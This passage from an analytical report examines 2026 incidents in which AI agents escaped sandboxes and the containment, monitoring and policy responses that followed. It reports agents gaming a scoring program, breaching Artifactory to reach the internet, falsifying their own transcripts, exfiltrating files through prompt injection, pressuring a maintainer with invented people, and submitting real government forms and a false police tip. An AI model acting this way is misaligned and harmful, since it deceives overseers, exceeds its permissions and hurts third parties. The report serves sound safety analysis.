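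- **4–6 July:** The agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and blocked the flaws they had found.
- **7 July:** The hacking evaluations resumed. Agents were on the internet again the next day, through a different flaw.

Agents had therefore first reached the internet at least 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. After the alert, OpenAI responded fairly quickly. On 20 July it blocked the evaluation, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and cut off the research environment's outgoing traffic. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the unreleased research model behind most of the attack.

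The evaluation had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

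Many of these agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for a way to fool the program that scored their work. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the agents' search for ready-made solutions. Neither account suggests that the agents had a goal beyond passing the test.

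Working together made the agents more capable. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to learn something useful to the others, and the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. A designer who tests a sandbox against one agent at a time would underestimate what a group can do.

The agents also tampered with the record. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. All the cases they saw were small, and the deception targeted the scoring program, not people. But investigators depend on the same transcripts, so logs need the tamper-proofing that Anderson required of a monitor.

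Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited the outside investigation mostly to 7 to 13 July. The account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone, although it is unflattering to the company.

After the breach, OpenAI required all work in this research environment to run in small virtual machines. In August, the security firm Trail of Bits found that an ordinary virtual machine is no longer enough to contain an agent with strong hacking skills, and Schneier (2026) endorses this conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green describes how another OpenAI agent got past the network controls in September, this time to contact an outside chatbot.

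### An approved address and an unapproved use

An attack on Claude Cowork succeeded even though every part of the boundary worked as designed. Cowork's network proxy permits traffic to Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it. Anthropic describes a report from outside the company in which a file in the user's folder contained planted instructions. Claude followed them and uploaded other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list.

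Anthropic had thought of the list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. It now thinks of each entry as permission for an agent to do anything it can do at that address. For example, a company might approve a server so that its coding assistant can download software libraries from it. If the server also accepts uploads, the assistant can publish files there too, whether or not anyone intended that.

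Anthropic fixed Cowork by checking whose account a request uses. It could write this rule fairly easily because it runs the service that receives the requests. An operator who approves someone else's service has to find out what that service allows and write a rule for each ability that could cause harm. Some of these rules can't be based on addresses. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) discusses an agent that books gym sessions, whose permissions specified which part of the booking system it could use but not whose reservations it could change.

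Anthropic had built the failed proxy itself. The company reports that the widely used isolation software underneath, including gVisor and the hypervisors, proved dependable, and it concludes that the software a team builds itself is often the weakest part. This favours small, standard components over custom ones, though a standard component given the same list would also have let the files through.

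In the February drill, Claude sent out the cloud passwords in 24 of 25 tries. It didn't have to get around any limits there either, because Claude Code was running on the user's machine and the user could read the passwords.

### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do, and attackers can download tools. It also switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

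In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it says that several cases came close and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented harm.

The agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes, as Scientific American notes. The virtual machines protected AISI's other systems, but systems outside AISI had no comparable protection. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI writes that instructions about internet use hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

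Errors in the instructions made the problem worse. In some runs, they led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without leaving the permitted area. But in other runs, an agent had what it needed and still left the area.

AISI detected the activity much sooner than OpenAI or Anthropic had detected theirs. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and on 28 July a general security monitor flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The monitor wasn't designed for evaluations, and AISI thinks one built for them could have flagged or blocked the behaviour earlier.

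On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases from testing and internal work, some of them on the websites of US government agencies. The company groups them into four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
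- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It got around limits in the tool that fetches web pages for it.

Some of these cases resemble AISI's, because the agent had access to a real website and its instructions left a gap. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's instructions forbade creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes a research model that was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version was unavailable, the model submitted the real form on the real site.

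Anthropic says that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the company names none of the organisations and leaves out some details to avoid exposing their weaknesses. Detection was slow again. The false tip dates from 18 July, and the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

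### Six runs in 141,006

The very low figure of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many of the other runs tested the boundary. A model that solves its exercise inside the environment doesn't need to look for a way out.

The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic's wider search found seven runs among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The same seven runs are about one in 1.3 million if only the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access are counted.

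A more useful measure would be how often a model does harm once it has the opportunity. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on a real network, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

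The runs were also not independent of one another. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face joined in, so an agent's behaviour depended greatly on whether it had found the board. At AISI, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included unsanctioned actions, but most of those actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused what it had left behind. The nine runs may therefore represent far fewer separate failures.

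The missing safeguards probably make the numbers worse than they would be in ordinary use. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's scaffold and standing instructions could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the evaluation more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Both developers ran these tests themselves, after they knew what to look for. The Cowork case and the February drill show that data can leave a product even when its usual safeguards are in place.

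There may also be incidents that nobody has found. Anthropic's first search missed one, and an expert consulted by Reuters suspects that leading companies have had other undetected or undisclosed incidents, according to Mint.

### Repairable faults or a deeper limit?

Companies that sell sandboxes tend to treat these incidents as engineering faults. The chief executive of Coder argues in TechRadar that badly built sandboxes are easy to escape, and that the Hugging Face incident "would have unfolded very differently" with a properly configured one. NVIDIA's Justin Boitano made a similar claim about his company's platform.

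Both men sell the remedy they recommend, but the evidence gives them considerable support, because engineers knew how to fix every fault in these cases. Closing a connection would have been enough in Irregular's environment. OpenAI had given many separate workloads the same Artifactory password. Green, who does not sell sandboxes, criticises the company for leaving a publicly known flaw in its Linux kernel unpatched for weeks. AISI could have restricted internet access in this exercise, as it did in all its other evaluations.

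The events of early July are harder to reconcile with this view. OpenAI found serious flaws in Artifactory and blocked them, but the agents got out again one day after the evaluations resumed. Repairing flaws one at a time is a poor strategy against agents that keep finding new ones. Removing the whole component works better, but agents still need packages. A read-only store of packages chosen in advance would be much easier to analyse than Artifactory, but agents could install only those packages.

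OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. Such independence is hard to achieve. In OpenAI's own environment, agents used the same service, Artifactory, to communicate with one another and to reach the internet, so its weaknesses undermined two protections that had looked separate.

Green's argument would apply even if no component had a flaw. Green observes, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package store, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. On the first message board, in May, the agents left notes in Artifactory using a password that OpenAI had given them to fetch packages, so a flawless sandbox with the same permissions would have allowed this too.

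Green then imagines the same thing happening outside a laboratory, with email, workplace chat or shared documents in place of the package store and people's personal AI assistants in place of the test agents. A computer worm needs an instruction that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the instruction on, and he thinks this arrangement supplies both. He cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, although he says nobody has yet seen this happen in the wild.

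The AISI tests provide a partial example. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. AISI's sandboxes could not prevent this because the website was outside them. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

Extending the boundary to cover such connections would make it enormous. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* argues that a boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. For an assistant that sends email, the boundary would have to include every recipient's computer and any agent that reads the recipient's messages. Anderson's standard requires a complete analysis, which nobody could do for all of those systems.

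Containment may still work despite Green's point. An operator can give each agent its own copy of a shared service, or stop agents from treating outside text as instructions, as multi-CaMeL tries to do. Both methods work best when one organisation controls all the agents and accepts some loss of usefulness. A hacking test meets those conditions because the testers can load the tools in advance and disconnect the network, but a personal assistant does not, because it has to read and answer messages from people, and increasingly from agents, that its owner doesn't control.

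## Will developers and operators adopt these constraints?

Whether companies have adopted a constraint depends largely on how burdensome it is. Sandboxes are in ordinary products because they let an agent work with less supervision. The other constraints are much rarer because they reduce the number of tasks an agent finishes, or require more expert work or cooperation between rivals.

### Sandboxes and approval fatigue

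Anthropic, OpenAI and GitLab all run agents in sandboxes. Anthropic at first relied on Claude Code's users to approve risky steps, because developers can read commands and already install untrusted software several times a week. Within weeks it saw *approval fatigue*, with users approving about 93% of requests and paying less attention to them.

Most of an agent's requests may well be harmless, so that figure doesn't by itself show that users were careless. The difficulty is spotting the few harmful requests. A developer who gets 100 requests a day and approves 93% of them refuses seven. The sandbox's 84% cut would leave 16 requests a day. Anthropic doesn't report whether users judged the remaining requests better.

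Experienced users approve requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They have mostly stopped checking each action and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Anthropic expects this approach to become less reliable as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

Claude Code's sandbox adds little delay, whereas Claude Cowork has to start a virtual machine. Anthropic moved Cowork's scaffold and local add-on programs outside that machine at least partly to make the product more reliable, since customers notice unreliability much sooner than a weaker boundary. Claude can now respond and help find the fault when the virtual machine fails to start, and updates to the machine no longer break the add-ons.

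Companies that buy Cowork lose live monitoring inside the virtual machine, and their security teams questioned this. Logs that arrive afterwards may not satisfy a company whose compliance rules depend on seeing what happens on every machine, so better isolation can make the product harder to sell.

Anthropic accepts the drawbacks of containment because it lets the company release agents with more access. Its engineers argue that agents can now do so much work that companies lose a lot by not deploying them, which favours adoption as long as the products can be made safe. In April 2026 the company held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the potential damage too great. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to build sandboxes, but also to loosen them where they make agents less useful.

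All these figures come from Anthropic's own usage records, so they cover only the customers of one vendor, which also sells the remedy. They can't show how many organisations isolate their agents. Measuring that would take an independent survey that included companies with no sandbox.

### Separating trusted and untrusted data

CaMeL and similar designs can stop leaks that a sandbox permits, but Sophos found no mainstream scaffold that used CaMeL or the simpler two-model pattern. Users' tasks fail more often under these designs, even with the strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested. Users see every failed task but rarely learn of the attacks that the design prevented, so vendors get complaints about the failures and little credit for the protection.

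Anthropic uses a less restrictive method, a classifier that checks tool results. The classifier adds a delay and misses some attacks, but the agent can still change its plan after each result. Anthropic also describes a partial form of separation, in which one agent reads untrusted material and passes only structured facts to the main agent, though the main agent may trust those facts too much.

Customers still have to check some tools themselves. A customer can inspect a tool installed on its own computer and keep using that version, but the owner of a remote tool can change it after the customer has approved it. Anthropic reviews the tools in its own directory and advises customers to treat all others as untrusted and to try them first on fake data in an isolated environment.

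### Proof gates and ARIA's change of course

Gates that require a proof before an AI acts are still mainly a research goal. ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple's programme for developing them, with £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a gatekeeper. By May 2026, ARIA had dropped part of the technical plan and was no longer relying on such a consensus forming.

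The technical change came first. ARIA had set aside £18 million, about 30% of the total, for machine-learning work on specialised AI systems that would use the programme's tools. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected ordinary models to gain many of the abilities he needed soon, without ARIA's funding.

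Shortly before applications for the next phase were due to close, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select no teams. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping it immediately. The chief executive agreed, and ARIA moved the £18 million to the toolkit for modelling and verification.

ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, such as power grids, and concentrated on cybersecurity. Existing cyber-physical projects could run to their scheduled end. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, added a political reason that he had not mentioned in November. She wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and that the programme would work on making society more resilient instead.

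The technical reason is mildly encouraging for proof gates, because they take less work to use if ordinary AI models can write the proofs. The political reason is more serious, because even a gatekeeper that works perfectly doesn't stop a company from selling its model without one.

A third reason, which combines the two, is that developers had less need for a restricted way to sell high-risk dual-use systems (those useful for both beneficial and harmful work) once they were selling them openly. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a restricted way of deploying AI that would be much safer than a general-purpose chat service. On the web page for Dalrymple's former programme, ARIA now explains that rapid progress falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

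The revised programme depends less on other people's cooperation. In November 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly connect over the internet. The operator of a water system could install one for its own protection, without waiting for an international agreement. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

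AI developers have their own reason to use the toolkit. Dalrymple says they are eager for difficult tasks to train new models on. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, but a proof has to cover every case, so a proof checker is much harder to cheat. But a developer could use the checker for training without ever placing one between its model and the outside world.

There is some evidence of industry interest. HASH, a start-up whose team ARIA funds, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and used the interviews to identify promising applications. But HASH is developing products in this area with industrial partners, and the interviews were meant to find uses for the method, not to measure how many companies had adopted it.

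### Hardware guarantees

Companies already pay for chips with attestation and confidential computing, mainly to keep their own secrets from the owners of the servers they rent. Under FlexHEG, a design that Petrie and colleagues proposed in April 2025, the chip's owner would pay for the guarantee processor and enclosure, but most of the benefit would go to rivals and regulators who want to know what the owner is doing.

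An owner acting alone has little reason to buy a chip that can block the owner's work. Petrie and Aarne guessed that buyers would tolerate only a small extra cost, even if regulations required the hardware. Owners have more reason to accept it if their rivals must install it too, because each gives up some freedom but gets evidence about the others. Rivals would need an agreement before the chips could be useful, but they won't trust an agreement until there are chips that can verify it.

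Ammann describes a similar problem for proofs, whose value depends on how many parties are willing to act on them. She lists confidential computing among the techniques that could help a regulator connect a proof to the system in use, but says these techniques need further work before they can do this.

### What the laboratories changed in 2026

The incidents of 2026 led Anthropic and OpenAI to accept burdens they had previously avoided. The table lists the main pauses and the largest procedural change.

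| Measure | Timing | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners | After the July disclosures | Running again by 31 August, under new rules |
| Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks in summer | Most training had resumed by 31 August; some environments were still paused |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, reported on 18 August | Ended |
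| OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Resumed on 1 October, without live internet access |
| OpenAI proposed safety cases for training | 28 September | In use by November |

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began moving staff to security, reliability and privacy work in early April, when it concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that about 150 product engineers moved, but it mentions this alongside the training pauses, which makes the move look like a response to the incidents. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers also moved to security work. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs.

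The effort was expensive, and it led Anthropic's computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. But it did not prevent the incidents at Irregular, and Anthropic admits that it missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. A developer that spends heavily on containment can still leave a gap wherever its models run on someone else's machines.

The new rules for partners address that gap. By default, a hacking test must run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation. The partner should also let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Each exercise must be solvable, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it. These rules put much of the work on the partner. They apply to partners testing models with reduced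 safeguards, not to ordinary customers.

OpenAI made larger changes to its research systems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that it had stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI still had many jobs waiting and its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

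OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model use it covers. Petrie and Aarne thought that chip buyers would accept an extra cost of that size only with high-level support. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that a developer will accept substantial overhead for safeguards after a serious incident, at least when it keeps control of them.

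The September pause followed another failure of OpenAI's network limits. Before training resumed, the company had its own agents attack the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents found weaknesses in the virtual machines, the network limits and the separation between tasks. OpenAI fixed these flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

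Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review, found several other weaknesses, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

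#### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants to require a safety case earlier, before a frontier training run may continue. This fits the events of 2026, in which models did harm before release. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities appear at each stage and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

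The proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Its containment measures are several layers of protection around both the sandbox and the infrastructure beneath it, continuous attempts to break those layers, and records that nobody can alter. The proposal includes such records because Wijk and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their transcripts.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety rules for AI training"), a second team member writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

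In June, staff responded to an alert about agents probing the network, but they misjudged the danger and let the evaluation continue. The automatic pause would not have helped, because it applies only when staff fail to acknowledge an alert. The dissent report is better suited to that kind of error. Still, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and a research leader who stops a run delays their own department's work.

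By November, OpenAI had made at least part of the proposal routine. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that gives each research job an identity number. Any job that uses an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The software that runs the models checks the number for each request, and a decision to stop a job cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

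OpenAI placed this check where the models run because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs. That placement brings the check closer to Anderson's requirement that a monitor always be invoked. If Control Room fails, every request is refused, so a fault can halt all the research that depends on it. GitLab chose the opposite default for its agents, letting jobs run without a sandbox if the sandbox couldn't start.

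These reforms were still in place on 18 November 2026, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. In it, the company wrote that it trained frontier models without live internet access and that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It acknowledged that its requirements slow the release of new models.

### Legal requirements

The leading developers must account for two sets of legal requirements. One is a California law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The other is the European Union's AI Act, which has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit both. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces "catastrophic" risks under the California law and "systemic" risks under the European one.

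OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies these processes to models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model will evade human oversight. This limit matters because an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. A law that covered only released products would not apply to the pre-release stage, when several of the 2026 incidents happened.

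A duty to assess and reduce risks also doesn't require a developer to install a particular barrier. The developer might meet it with a sandbox, a classifier or more training, depending on what the regulator accepts. Technical guidance can be more specific. Anthropic refers companies to ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, and to advice from six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre, on adopting AI agents. Companies have to follow such documents only if a law or contract requires it.

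In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States based on a model's capabilities, and promised to support state legislation until Congress acted (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

Outside assessment has so far depended on OpenAI's promise, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to accept independent assessments of its safety controls. NDTV Profit describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company has since given access to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first projects focus on alignment and monitoring, and include two METR assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. This work is useful, but it is not the same as testing whether sandboxes can contain the models.

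Lawsuits may create stronger pressure. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the state wins, weak containment could become expensive even if no law specifies how to build a sandbox. But courts act only after harm has occurred, and a company can't know in advance how much containment would satisfy a court.

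Chip-level rules face a more basic obstacle because the devices designed to enforce a limit on training spread over thousands of chips don't yet exist in large numbers. A legislature could require attestation, which is already commercially available, but attestation can't enforce such a limit.

### Competition between developers

A developer that pauses bears the burden alone, while others share the benefit of a safer industry. In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI wrote that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

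Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, suggest common standards as a remedy. Each developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed an agreed capability threshold. Careful developers would then lose less ground to careless ones. But Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have.

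It also needs a measure of capability that rivals can trust. OpenAI favours *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own values, but they come from internal code, and outsiders, including a competitor deciding whether to slow down, can't verify them.

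Developers can still choose restraint when they have little to lose by it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deception and a tendency to exceed its permissions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi argued that this left Anthropic clearly ahead with Opus 5.5, so Anthropic could hold back its next top model until the end of the year with little downside. He made an exception if a rival caught up, which fits the incentive developers face, because this kind of restraint lasts only while the developer is ahead.

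Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, though it says the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. In August it had called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027. Such a body could make sandboxing rules and safety cases uniform among its members, and members would no longer have to fear that the others were skipping the work. Companies that stayed outside would still have the advantage of skipping it.

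### Models that anyone can run

Even a standard that bound every leading developer would not bind people who run *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. OpenAI can stop one of its research jobs because the request passes through OpenAI's software. Someone who downloads a model can run it on their own computer and choose its scaffold, permissions and monitor, or do without them.

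Many of these operators will still use a sandbox because, like Claude Code's users, they want to protect their own files and passwords. They have much less reason to adopt limits that protect strangers, such as a rule against probing other people's servers, and an operator who intends an attack will remove those limits. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but external constraints were supposed to make such safeguards inside the model unnecessary.

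Limits can still apply to the systems such a model needs to reach. A verified firewall works the same way whether the attacker uses a rented model or a downloaded one, and a DNA synthesis machine that accepts only approved sequences does so regardless of who designed the request. This is a good argument for ARIA's shift towards resilience, but it also means that the owners of very many ordinary systems have to act, rather than a few AI companies.

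Chips with built-in limits could reach these operators too, since every model needs hardware, but only as new chips replaced old ones. A model small enough to run on an ordinary computer might never need a restricted chip. Meanwhile, a water company can install a firewall without anyone else's agreement, though it has to pay for it, and the firewall protects only the connections that pass through it.
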